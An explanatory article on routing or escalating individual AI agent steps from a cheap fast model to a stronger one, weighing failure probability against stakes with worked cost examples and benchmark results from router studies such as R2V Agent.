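# Escalating consequential agent steps from fast models to stronger reasoners

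## What it means to escalate a step

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools (such as a search function, a file editor or a command line) and reading the results, in a loop, until it judges the task complete. Developers who run many agents often split this work between two models. A cheap, fast model acts by default, and a larger model, or a slower reasoning mode that writes out a long chain of thought before answering, takes over the few steps that seem to need it. Handing over a step this way is called escalation, and the hard part is identifying which steps need it. A cascade is an arrangement that starts with the fast model and escalates in response to some signal.

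### The loop and its bill

Coding agents such as OpenHands and Claude Code use a model in a loop to search a repository, edit files and run shell commands. The model writes an action, the surrounding software executes it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model rereads the whole conversation before writing the next action. A step is one model call and the action it produces, and a trajectory is all the steps of one task, in order.

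The expense comes from rereading. According to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on the token cost of coding agents, every call receives the conversation so far, so usage grows with both the number of calls and the length of what each call replays. If each step adds 2,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for), the thirtieth step reads 60,000 tokens, and by then the run has read 930,000 in total. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the reading. Prompt caching, a discount on text the provider has already processed, lowers the price but not the number of tokens.

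Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software issues and found that an agentic coding task used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. The choice of model multiplies this cost. *Planner-as-Router* (2026) puts the per-token price of a frontier model such as Claude Opus at 5 to 25 times that of a small one such as Claude Haiku. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are also slow. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, cite runs of 20 to 35 steps that took tens of minutes and could cost more than a dollar per run with a large model at every step.

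Much of that money is wasted because many steps don't need the strongest model. *AgentRouter* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a seven-step document workflow in which planning and cross-document synthesis need a capable model, while retrieving passages and formatting fields do not. Across 2,400 test trajectories from four kinds of work, only 14.2% of steps needed the top one of four model tiers, meaning that no cheaper tier came within 2% of its quality. The share was 26.3% for code generation and 8.7% for document analysis. The top tier was GPT-4o, which is now old, so the exact share will not carry over to current pairs of models, but steps will probably still differ in whether they need the stronger one. Slow reasoning can even do harm on simple steps. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, describes models that spend more than twenty reasoning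 steps on a three-step problem and sometimes end up with a worse answer.

### Routing, cascading and advising

A fast model and a stronger one can share work in several ways, and the literature uses the terms for them loosely. In routing, a component called a router picks a model before any model has answered. In cascading, the fast model answers first, something scores its output, and the stronger model is used only if the score is poor. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) shows that routing depends on a forecast of how well a model will do on a request, while cascading depends on a judgment of an answer that already exists. The judgment can draw on more information, but the fast model has to run even when its answer is discarded. Production systems often combine the two, according to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient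 LLM Inference*, a survey by Moslem and Kelleher (2026).

A cascade over agent steps has to score each action after the fast model proposes it and before it runs. Otherwise, a bad action may already have run by the time the stronger model is called, and that model can sometimes be used only to repair the damage. A chat system does not have this problem because it can discard a bad answer before anyone reads it.

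In advising, the stronger model guides the fast model but never calls a tool itself. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a version in which the fast, cheap model runs the task from start to finish and consults the stronger one when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. The stronger model reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. Its advice is typically 400–700 tokens long, which keeps the cost down. However, the fast model still writes every action and may carry out good advice badly.

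### From one decision per query to one per step

The cascade for commercial language models dates to *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). In one case study, models had to identify from financial headlines which way the price of gold was heading. The system sent each headline first to GPT-J, a small open model, and a still smaller classifier scored the answer from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.96, the system accepted the answer. Otherwise it sent the headline to a mid-priced model, whose answer needed a score of only 0.37, and then to GPT-4 if that answer also fell short. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were right on some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that the better-known figure from *FrugalGPT*, a saving of up to 98%, comes from a different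 operating point.

A year later, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) dropped the trial answer in *RouteLLM*. Their router estimates from the query alone how likely a strong model's answer is to beat a weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if that probability reaches a set threshold. They trained it mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. It cut costs by more than half on popular benchmarks with little loss of quality. The models in both studies are obsolete, but later work still uses both designs as baselines.

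Both designs treat a request as a single unit with one answer. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), an agent for machine-learning tasks, was an early attempt to escalate individual steps within a task. It passed a step to GPT-4 when the cheap model kept producing badly formatted output or chose an action it had already repeated several times in a row. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025) switched models between the steps of a written chain of reasoning. In 2026, a series of systems began to choose a model at each call an agent makes. *TwinRouterBench* (2026), a benchmark for such routers, treats that choice as dependent on everything that has happened in the trajectory up to that call.

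A request to an agent often does not show how hard the work will be. In *SWE-Router*, Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) give the example of two similar bug reports, one of which hides a typo and the other a rewrite across several modules. No router, however well trained, can tell them apart from the text alone. *SWE-Router* therefore lets the cheaper, weaker model explore for three turns, then uses a trained predictor to estimate from the partial trajectory whether that model will eventually succeed. Routers are scored from 0, no better than mixing the two models at random, to 1, the strong model's success rate at the weak model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the weak model and Gemini 3 Pro as the strong one, the router scored 0.78 when given those three turns, about 0.15 higher than when given only the bug report. The paper also proves that the extra information can never make the best possible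 decision worse, but this applies to an ideal decision-maker, and a trained predictor can still misread the trajectory.

Even that system decides only once, and difficulty keeps changing after the third turn. *R2V Agent* (Hemadri, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual causes as flaky tool calls, truncated results and earlier mistakes that compound. Truncated results are particularly troublesome because they can look complete. If a file listing breaks off halfway, the agent may get a routine count wrong without noticing. Paul and Nandy note that a subtly wrong result from a cheap model forces the frontier model to reason over corrupted context at the next step, so a stronger model brought in late may build on the error.

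If difficulty varies within a task, it should matter which steps the stronger model handles. *EdgeWise* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at NVIDIA on coding tasks, using a 9-billion-parameter model by default and sending randomly chosen steps to GPT-5.5. With about 40% of steps going to GPT-5.5, success varied widely between random allocations. Some allocations matched GPT-5.5 working alone while costing at least 25% less, but selecting the best ones afterwards is weaker evidence than it seems, because agents' results vary from run to run anyway. A second analysis gives stronger evidence. Across 2,400 trajectories, comparing only runs with the same task and budget, success correlated modestly with the share of writing and editing steps that GPT-5.5 handled (0.20, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.30). The correlations for testing, navigating and waiting steps were not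 distinguishable from zero.

### Difficulty and stakes

All of these systems identify difficult steps, which the fast model is likely to get wrong. They don't account for stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong step would do, including whether anyone could undo it.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free space on its cloud account. The agent lists the storage volumes and finds a large one that isn't attached to any machine. To learn whether anything still depends on it, the agent opens an access log. The log has thousands of lines, several date formats, and entries from services that have since been renamed. A fast model may well misread it, and a stronger one would probably do better. But reading the log doesn't change it, so if the first reading looks doubtful, the agent can read it again, which takes little time or money.

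The next step is to delete the volume. A small model can easily write the command, which is one line containing a verb and the volume's identifier. If the volume held the only copy of the customer records and nobody took a snapshot, no later step can recover them.

A misread log does no harm until the agent acts on it, so the last chance to catch the mistake is just before the deletion. Checking the command alone will not catch it, because the command is well formed. The check must also establish whether this is the right volume and whether a copy exists, which requires information from elsewhere in the trajectory or outside it.

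Agents do make errors of this kind. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. The second case involved a large model doing a routine chore, so using a stronger model doesn't guarantee that such errors won't happen. Some steps may need a backup or a human's approval more than a better model.

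Most routers cannot represent this distinction. Moslem and Kelleher observe that sending a hard query to a weak model risks a wrong answer, while sending an easy one to a strong model only wastes money and time. Most of the methods they reviewed nevertheless combine both errors into a single score, typically an error rate with a cost penalty. Such a score counts a misread log and a destroyed database as one error each. The *EdgeWise* result about writing and editing steps has the same limit. Although those steps change things, the correlation is not evidence about stakes, because it is based only on whether the task succeeded and treats a harmless failure the same as a ruinous one.

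*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026), an engineer's account of his own workloads, instead sorts steps into judgment, which means deciding what is correct, and labor, which means carrying out something already specified. If the acceptance check can't be written before the step runs, the step is judgment and goes to the frontier model. This rule catches many steps that a difficulty score would miss, such as an instruction to "update the config to match" that turns out to require choosing between two values. But deleting a named volume counts as labor, since the acceptance check is just that the volume no longer exists. The rule would therefore send the choice of volume, where most of the risk enters, to the stronger model and leave the irreversible command to the cheapest one.

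### The parts of a cascade

A cascade over agent steps has four parts, which operate in a fixed order. The first is a signal, which is evidence that the current step needs the stronger model. This may be the fast model's own uncertainty, or a score from a verifier, a program or model that rates a proposed action or a result. It may also come from a monitor, a small model that checks the trajectory for signs of trouble, as in the computer-use cascade of Wei and colleagues. *AgentCollab* (2026) has the fast model report at every step whether it is making progress. The proposed action can be a signal too. For example, a command to delete data from a company's live storage deserves attention even when the model is confident in it.

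If the score measures risk, the router escalates steps that score above a threshold. Chen and colleagues scored reliability instead, so their cascade escalated steps that scored below the threshold. Lowering a risk threshold gives more protection but costs more. The threshold means little unless the score is well calibrated, meaning that about one in five steps scored at 0.2 fail. In the cloud account, a single threshold on a difficulty score will tend to escalate the log but not the deletion.

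The next step is the handoff, which transfers context and control to the stronger model. Son and colleagues restart the task from its original description and discard the fast model's turns, partly because a strong model that reads a weak model's reasoning tends to adopt its mistakes. Shi and colleagues instead let the large model continue from where the small one stopped, and they compare several options for what context to give it. Restarting works well if the fast model has only read information, but once it has deleted something, the stronger model can't start from the original state.

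The last question is when control returns to the fast model. In *EdgeWise*, the fast model resumes after every delegated step. *AgentCollab* gives the stronger model a bounded number of steps first, and in *SWE-Router* the stronger model finishes the job. Returning control early saves money, but it can put the fast model back in the situation it couldn't handle, or make the two models alternate repeatedly. The timing also determines which model takes the next action, so if control returns as soon as the stronger model has finished with the log, the fast model writes the delete command.

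## When a step is worth escalating

Escalating a step pays when the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than the extra cost of the call. Let p_f be the probability that the fast model gets the step wrong, p_s the probability that the stronger model gets the same step wrong, L the loss if the step goes wrong, and c the extra cost of using the stronger model. If the fast model keeps the step, the expected loss is p_f × L. If the stronger model takes it, the expected loss is p_s × L, plus the extra cost c. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

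(p_f − p_s) × L > c

Difficulty matters only through the gap between the two models, and stakes matter through L. Dividing by L and rearranging turns the rule into a threshold on the fast model's failure probability: a step is worth escalating when p_f > p_s + c/L. As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero, and any improvement the stronger model offers becomes enough to justify escalating. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives an equivalent rule for a small model that can hand over partway through an answer, with an added term for the computing the small model would still have to do.

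The extra cost of escalating is more than the difference between the two models' list prices. Shaikh also counts the tokens that the stronger model must reread, which may be most of the bill late in a long trajectory. Switching models also loses the discount on cached text. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) mentions this loss as a reason routing turn by turn can backfire.

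### The log and the deletion, in numbers

The cloud-storage task from the previous section shows how the rule works. The numbers are invented. Suppose a call costs $0.002 with the fast model and $0.10 with the stronger one, so escalation costs an extra $0.098.

| | Reading the log | Deleting the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model's failure probability | 30% | 0.2% |
| Stronger model's failure probability | 10% | 0.1% |
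| Loss if the step fails | $0.20 | $20,000 |
| Expected benefit of escalating | $0.04 | $20 |
| Extra cost of escalating | $0.098 | $0.098 |
| Escalate? | No | Yes |

The fast model is 150 times as likely to fail on the log as on the deletion, and the stronger model improves the log by 20 percentage points against a tenth of a point for the deletion. The deletion is still the step to escalate. (If the fast model has already proposed an action, its own call is spent and escalating costs the full $0.10, which changes neither decision.)

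A router that escalates whenever the failure probability exceeds 5% gets both steps wrong. It spends $0.098 on the log to save $0.04, then lets the fast model delete the volume, which gives up an expected $20. No threshold on failure probability alone can escalate the deletion without also escalating the log, because the deletion is less likely to fail. A threshold above 30% escalates neither step, and one below 0.2% escalates both.

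Escalating the deletion is worthwhile for any loss above $98, so the estimate of the loss can be far off without changing the decision. The decision is more sensitive to the failure probabilities. A developer would need roughly 23,000 trials of each model to distinguish a 0.2% failure rate from a 0.1% one at the usual standards of significance, and nobody is likely to run that many for one kind of command. In practice, the developer has to assume that the stronger model is safer here. If it is actually worse by a tenth of a percentage point, escalation adds $20 of expected loss instead of removing it.

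Making a step reversible can be worth far more than giving it to a stronger model. Even when the assumption holds, the stronger model leaves an expected loss of $20. Suppose a snapshot of the volume costs $1 and reduces the loss from a wrong deletion to the $5 worth of time it takes to restore the data. The fast model's expected loss then drops from $40 to one cent. Escalating the deletion would save only half a cent, so it would no longer be worth it.

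The $0.20 loss for the log also rests on the assumption that something will catch a misreading before the deletion. If one misreading in 10,000 led the agent to destroy the only copy of the data, that would add $2 to the loss. The benefit of escalating the log would rise to $0.44, and escalation would be worth its cost. So L has to include the later harm from a mistake, adjusted for the chance that a check prevents it.

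The rule as written also compares only two options, escalating now or leaving the step to the fast model. Shaikh adds a third option, waiting, because a little more output from the small model may show whether it needs help. In a simulation, a policy that ignored this option escalated 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right. A policy that allowed for it escalated 40%, got 96.0% right and used less compute. The simulated data were generated to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the size of the difference means little for real models. Waiting is also possible for some agent steps, such as reading more of a log before asking for help, but an agent has to decide whether to escalate a delete command before sending it.

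### Putting a price on failure

Someone has to supply a value for L. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) define the price of an error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one error, and they price delay the same way, in dollars per second. In their medical diagnosis example, they multiply an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which they estimate from claim rates at about 1 in 1,500, to get $333 per error. This figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it reflects the loss to the doctor's insurer more than the loss to the patient.

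At error prices like these, cascades often stop being worthwhile. Zellinger and Thomson tested three on hard mathematics questions and found that sending every question straight to the large model generally did better once an error cost more than $0.10, assuming delay cost nothing. This is because a large L lowers the threshold p_s + c/L so far that almost every question qualifies for escalation, and most of the small model's answers are paid for and then discarded. One cascade, however, stayed ahead at error prices of up to $10,000 because its first model was unusually good at judging its own answers.

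These experiments set the same price of error for every question. In an agent's trajectory, a mistake can cost a few cents at one step and thousands of dollars at another, so a few high-stakes steps don't justify running the whole task on the stronger model.

### One penalty for every step

The router that Hemadri and colleagues built for *R2V Agent* uses a simpler version of the rule. Its loss function has three prices: c_fast for a call to the fast model, c_strong for a call to the stronger one, and a penalty κ (kappa) for keeping a step on which the fast model fails. Let e be 1 if the router escalates and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be 1 if the fast model would fail and 0 otherwise. Then

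loss = c_fast × (1 − e) + c_strong × e + κ × y × (1 − e)

If q is the probability that y is 1, keeping the step costs c_fast + κq on average, and escalating it costs c_strong. The router should escalate when

q ≥ (c_strong − c_fast) / κ

Hemadri and colleagues set the two costs at 1 and 50 but report no value for κ, so the values here are illustrations. If κ is 100, the threshold is 49/100, or 0.49. If κ is 1,000, it is 0.049. If κ is less than 49, the threshold reaches its cap of 1 and the router keeps every step whose failure isn't certain. (In their training data y marks whether the fast model goes on to fail the whole task, so q is a forecast about the rest of the run and not about one action.)

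The loss function uses the same κ for every step. The costs in the cloud example have the same 1-to-50 ratio, with one unit equal to $0.002, so a κ of 100 corresponds to a loss of $0.20 and a κ of 1,000 to a loss of $2. If q is the failure probability in the table, a router with κ at 100 escalates neither the log nor the deletion. With κ at 1,000, it escalates the log but not the deletion, making the same two mistakes as the 5% threshold.

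It also assumes that the stronger model never fails, so an escalated step carries no failure penalty. In Shaikh's test on real models, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model failed 97 of 257 programming tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family failed 43 of those 97 as well. A router that expected escalation to fix all 97 failures would have overestimated the benefit by about 80%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) make the same assumption in *Act or Escalate?* for agents that hand decisions to a person. In their version, if a wrong decision is four times as bad as asking, the agent should act only when it is at least 75% sure. The assumption is reasonable there because they define the right answer as whatever the person prefers, but it is much less reasonable when the decision goes to another model.

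Both assumptions can be dropped. The extension that follows is the present author's own and does not appear in Hemadri and colleagues' paper. Give each step t its own penalty κ_t, and charge it whichever model fails. If q_f and q_s are the two models' failure probabilities, the router should escalate when

q_f ≥ q_s + (c_strong − c_fast) / κ_t

For the log, κ_t is 100 and the threshold is 0.10 + 0.49, or 59%, well above the fast model's 30%. For the deletion, κ_t is 10 million and the threshold is just over 0.1%, which the fast model's 0.2% exceeds. The log's threshold is almost 600 times the deletion's, and the router now correctly escalates only the deletion.

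Varying κ without the q_s term would make the router escalate some steps for no benefit. Suppose nothing in the trajectory shows whether a copy of the volume exists, so both models have the same 0.2% chance of destroying the only copy. The router would escalate the deletion because the penalty is high, but the risk would stay the same. With q_s included, the router leaves the step with the fast model, and the remaining $40 of expected loss is a reason to take a snapshot or ask a person.

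*R2V Agent* has no mechanism for setting κ_t for each action. A severity scale could be a starting point, such as the one in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which grades actions by reversibility, scope and the access they grant. Such a scale only ranks actions, so a developer would still have to assign a value of κ_t to each level.

The penalty matters even more when calls are limited. *R2V Agent* stops escalating once its budget of stronger-model calls runs out. With a single κ, a run of difficult but harmless steps can exhaust that budget before the agent reaches the deletion. A router that accounted for the stakes of each step could save a call for the deletion.

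Varying stakes also require better calibration. Hemadri et al. and Shaikh both prove that, at the cost-minimising threshold, acting on estimated probabilities instead of true ones costs at most the penalty times the average error in the estimate. If the estimates are off by one percentage point on average, that limit is $0.002 for a step like the log and $200 for a step like the deletion. The actual cost is usually lower, because an error adds cost only when it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold. But failures tend to be rare in the highest-stakes steps, which leaves few examples to calibrate on.

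### Where the stronger model helps most

It would be natural to expect the gap between the models to widen as steps get harder. It does so only up to a point. The Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty d on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − d), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Wang and colleagues apply it to language models. If the stronger model has ability θ₁ and the fast one θ₂, the gain in accuracy from escalating is

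σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

The gain is largest at d = (θ₁ + θ₂)/2, midway between the two abilities, and falls towards zero in both directions, because both models succeed on very easy questions and fail on very hard ones. With abilities of 2 and 0 and a difficulty of 1, the stronger model is right 73% of the time and the fast one 27%, a gain of 46 percentage points. At a difficulty of 5, the figures are about 5% and 1%, a gain of 4 points. A router that ranked questions by the fast model's chance of failure would put the hardest questions first, although escalating them helps little.

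Real results follow the same pattern. Wang and colleagues assembled 800 benchmark questions for a study of commercial routers. On that set, escalating questions between the 60th and 80th percentiles of difficulty gave accuracy about 6 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a router should escalate the hardest questions, because users would want the more capable model to try even if it will probably fail. They call this a judgment that readers may reject. The expected-loss rule can accommodate it if the stronger model's failures are less harmful. For example, a stronger model that fails by stopping and reporting a problem does less harm than a fast model that fails by deleting the wrong volume. A developer would then compare p_f × L_f with p_s × L_s + c, using a separate loss for each model. Such a difference in harm seems plausible for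 agents, but a developer who relies on it needs evidence about how each model fails as well as how often.

The benefit is also the Rasch gain multiplied by L, not the gain alone. Deleting a named volume is at the easy end of the scale, where the gain is tiny, but the high stakes make up for it.

### When the fast model's confidence is enough

Many cascades use only the first model's confidence, escalating when it is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this is good enough. They first showed that the best possible rule for a cascade of two classifiers is to pass an input on when the second model's probability of being right exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of calling the second. This is the expected-loss rule with the loss set to 1 for every mistake.

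Thresholding the first model's confidence does just as well if the second model offers a larger improvement on inputs where the first model is less likely to be right. The simplest case is a second model with the same error rate on every input. Hemadri and colleagues' loss function assumes a second model that never fails, so it needs only a threshold on q. The result also assumes that the confidence reflects the true probability of being right, which a real model's score may not.

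Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence goes wrong:

- The second model is a specialist. If it is excellent on some inputs and poor on others, a confidence threshold will also send it inputs that the first model handles better.
- The labels are noisy. If the correct answer is partly random, both models are reduced to guessing, and the cascade pays for a more expensive guess.
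- The data have changed since training. Confidence that was reliable on the old data may be misleading on the new.

The experiments use image classifiers, so the theory applies to agents better than the numerical results do. Agents do encounter something like label noise. When a tool returns only half of a file, the fast model may rightly be unsure what the rest contains, but the stronger model doesn't have the missing half either. Running the tool again is better than escalating.

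Zellinger and Thomson give a formula that separates these effects. A cascade's error rate equals that of random escalation at the same frequency, plus the covariance between escalating and the stronger model being wrong, minus the covariance between escalating and the fast model being wrong. Covariance measures how much two events tend to occur together. Escalating inputs that the fast model gets wrong therefore lowers the error rate, but this benefit shrinks or disappears if the stronger model gets the same inputs wrong.

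The obvious remedy is to predict the gap without first running the second model. Jitkrittum and colleagues train a small network to do this from the first model's outputs. It helps in all three problem cases, though it can overfit, and it adds little when the second model's errors are hard to predict. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (Warren and Dras, 2025) applies the idea to language models, testing a small LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters and a large one with 70 billion on multiple-choice questions. A much smaller proxy model reads the question and predicts how confident the large model would be. A classifier combines that prediction with signals from inside the small model to estimate the chance that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. This reduced the number of questions passed to the large model by up to 42.5%.

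Simple confidence thresholds can still work well. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades on educational assessment. The Claude and GPT cascades scored answers about as well as their large models alone, with no statistically detectable difference. The Gemini cascade did measurably worse because its small model was poorly calibrated.

None of this theory covers steps with different stakes. When stakes differ, a constant error rate in the stronger model no longer justifies a confidence threshold by itself, because steps should be escalated in order of the gap between the two models' error rates times the loss from an error. If the stronger model in the cloud example never failed, escalating the log would be worth $0.06 and escalating the deletion $40, but ranking by the fast model's confidence would still put the log first.

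### Giving weight to the worst cases

A certain loss of $40 and a 0.2% chance of losing $20,000 have the same expected loss. A large company might treat them as equally bad, but a small one that could not survive losing $20,000 should not. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, accounts for the worst cases by averaging the loss over only the worst share α of outcomes. Suppose one router loses $1 on every run, and another loses nothing on 95 runs out of 100 and $20 on each of the other five. Both lose $1 per run on average. With α at 20%, the first has a CVaR of $1 and the second a CVaR of $5, because its worst 20 runs lose $100 in total.

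For rare disasters, CVaR depends heavily on α. When the fast model deletes the volume, the average loss is $40, but the CVaR is $200 with α at 20% and the full $20,000 with α at 0.2%. Escalating the step halves all three figures.

Hemadri and colleagues train their router on CVaR as well as average loss. They replay each task under several sets of disruptions, such as flaky tools and truncated output, and compute the average routing loss per step for each set. Training then minimises the overall average, plus a penalty when the CVaR across the sets exceeds a limit ε. The penalty's weight rises for as long as the CVaR stays above the limit. This discourages a router that has a low loss on most runs but fails badly when the tools malfunction. Tightening α from 0.20 to 0.05 and ε from 0.10 to 0.02 raised the share of escalated steps from 27% to 57%, but raised the success rate by only about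 0.3 percentage points.

This scheme still ranks runs as worst when they have many likely failures, regardless of how much harm any one failure would do. It assigns every failure the same κ, and averaging over the steps of a run dilutes any single mistake. The router therefore treats a 40-step run that ends by destroying the customer records as no worse than one that ends with a wrong count of log entries. CVaR would distinguish the two only if the loss for each step already reflected its stakes.

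## Estimating failure from uncertainty and verifier scores

The escalation rule requires an estimate of how likely the fast model is to get the current step wrong. Most step-level routers base this estimate on the fast model's uncertainty, a verifier's score for the proposed action, or both. *R2V Agent* uses both, and Hemadri and colleagues tested it with one missing.

### From five candidates to one decision

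The router goes through the same sequence at every step, before any action runs:

1. The fast model reads the trajectory so far and proposes five candidate actions.
2. A verifier scores each candidate from 0 to 1, and the best-scoring one becomes the fast model's proposal.
3. A program summarises the candidates, their scores and the state of the run in fifteen numbers, called features.
4. A small neural network converts the features into a probability that the fast model will fail.
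5. If the probability reaches the threshold and some of the budget for stronger-model calls remains, the stronger model writes the action. Otherwise the fast model's proposal runs.

Several features measure uncertainty. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads those probabilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

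Two tokens at 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, while tokens at 98% and 2% give 0.10. A related feature, log-probability, is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. The router also measures how much the five candidates disagree in wording and in meaning.

Five more features describe the verifier's scores (mean, standard deviation, spread, best and worst). The rest record the run's progress and the lengths of the context and the goal. None of the features describes what the action would do, so the router treats deleting a file the same as listing one if the scores match.

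The verifiers are sets of hand-written rules. For Python problems, the verifier runs the code on a quick test and checks its structure. For household tasks, it rates the latest observation and the type of action, compares the action's words with the goal, and lowers the score for repetition. For shell tasks, it searches the terminal output for signs of success or failure and sorts commands into six categories (evaluating, building, running, installing, writing and exploring), with no category for deleting.

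The neural network has about 10,000 parameters and trains in 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. Generating the candidate actions uses more compute, because the fast model writes five for every one it takes. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (Younesi, 2026) avoids some of this computation by scoring a single proposal first and sampling more only when that score is ambiguous.

### A label for the whole run

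Hemadri and colleagues trained the network on runs in which the fast model worked alone. They labelled every step in a run 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

Suppose a shell task takes twenty commands, and the fourteenth overwrites a file that the final test needs. All twenty steps get the label 1, including the directory listing at the start. If the agent instead deletes the wrong file, restores it from a backup and passes the test, the deletion gets the label 0. A deletion that nobody repairs also gets the label 0 if the test doesn't check for the missing file. In the cloud-storage example, a benchmark that checked only whether the agent had freed enough space would count the loss of the customer records as a success.

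The network therefore predicts failure of the whole task, not whether this step is wrong or how much harm it would do. With this label, nobody has to judge individual steps, and the router can escalate before an error becomes visible. But the label can't show which step caused a run to fail, or whether the stronger model would have prevented the failure.

Younesi's labels are closer to the failure probability in the escalation rule. The benchmark checks whether each action the fast model proposes would be wrong, and the router learns to predict the result. These labels still count all wrong actions equally, so Younesi adds a separate risk tier for each action, from read-only to destructive. In a test on 52 tasks, adding the tiers reduced wrong high-risk actions from three to two at the same escalation rate. That difference is too small to mean much, and the test contained no destructive actions.

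### Success and escalation rates

Hemadri and colleagues tested their router on three benchmarks. HumanEval+ has 164 Python problems, for which the agent writes, tests and submits code. ALFWorld has 250 household tasks in a simulated home, where the agent types commands such as "take" and "heat". TerminalBench has 89 shell tasks, such as repairing a damaged Git history. The four fast models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and all had first learned to imitate successful runs by stronger models.

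The researchers also disturbed the runs with tool errors, truncated output, missing or reordered lines, malicious instructions, and misleading snippets of text. The shell tasks had only the tool errors, truncated output, and missing lines.

The table compares the learned router with one that escalates when token entropy passes a threshold and one that applies the verifier's rules without learning. The oracle router has advance information on which runs the fast model will fail. Each cell gives the success rate followed by the share of steps escalated, both averaged over the four fast models.

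| | ALFWorld | TerminalBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 64.6% / 0% | 81.1% / 0% | 91.9% / 0% |
| Entropy router | 64.6% / 0.0% | 87.4% / 4.1% | 92.9% / 0.8% |
| Rule-based router | 98.4% / 99.9% | 95.0% / 66.0% | 97.4% / 26.6% |
| Learned router (R2V) | 98.2% / 41.7% | 93.3% / 33.9% | 94.3% / 0.6% |
| Oracle router | 98.6% / 35.4% | 97.8% / 18.4% | 98.6% / 8.1% |
| Stronger model alone | 98.7% / 100% | 98.1% / 100% | 98.8% / 100% |

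The learned router made the most difference on ALFWorld. The entropy router escalated nothing there, so its 64.6% success rate is just the fast model's. The learned router came within half a point of the stronger model while leaving more than half the steps to the fast one. The rule-based router did equally well, but only by escalating nearly every step.

On TerminalBench, which was harder, the learned router escalated nearly twice as many steps as the oracle and still failed three times as many tasks (6.7% against 2.2%). Results varied widely between fast models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the router escalated 67.2% of steps and completed 95.5% of tasks. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it escalated 13.2% of steps and completed 89.2% of tasks, the lowest of the four fast models. Entropy was more useful here than on ALFWorld, adding 6.3 points for 4.1% of steps.

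A router could in principle do better than the oracle. On HumanEval+ and ALFWorld, the oracle's escalation rate equals the share of steps that belong to failed runs, which suggests that it escalates every step of those runs. A router that could find the step where a run goes wrong might need far fewer calls to the stronger model.

On HumanEval+, the crude rules beat the learned router by 3.1 points but escalated over 40 times as many steps. Which router is better depends on the cost of failure. At the call prices in the cloud example, the rule-based router costs about 2.5 cents more per step, or 13 cents more for a five-step task. That is worth paying if a failed task costs more than about $4. (The learned router's results for the four fast models actually average 93.3%, not the 94.3% in the table, which would lower the break-even point further.)

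All these figures warrant caution. The paper lists evaluation as an offline job that takes less than a minute on a CPU, so the success rates probably come from recorded runs, not from two models working together live. The TerminalBench test set has only about 14 distinct tasks, replayed with different disturbances. The paper also includes no comparison with escalating steps at random, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing the right steps.

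Younesi compared a trained router with random escalation on 100 short tasks involving calendars, email, files and web search. The fast model alone completed 48% of them. Escalating a random 30% of actions raised this to 60%, and the router reached 69% while escalating the same share. More than half of the router's improvement therefore came from using the stronger model for some actions, regardless of which ones, and the other 9 points could be due to chance (p = 0.108).

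### What removing features shows

Hemadri and colleagues tested which features matter by blanking out groups of them for one fast model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The cells again give success and escalation rates.

| Features left | ALFWorld | TerminalBench | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 98.3% / 41.2% | 95.7% / 16.3% | 92.4% / 0.4% |
| All except verifier scores | 62.6% / 19.8% | 90.6% / 2.2% | 92.4% / 1.5% |
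| All except entropy | 62.6% / 31.8% | 91.8% / 12.0% | 92.3% / 0.3% |
| Verifier scores only | 97.9% / 78.5% | 94.8% / 20.7% | 94.4% / 6.3% |
| Entropy only | 64.6% / 2.4% | 87.6% / 18.7% | 96.0% / 20.4% |
| Log-probabilities only | 96.5% / 64.3% | 91.0% / 5.4% | 94.1% / 1.5% |

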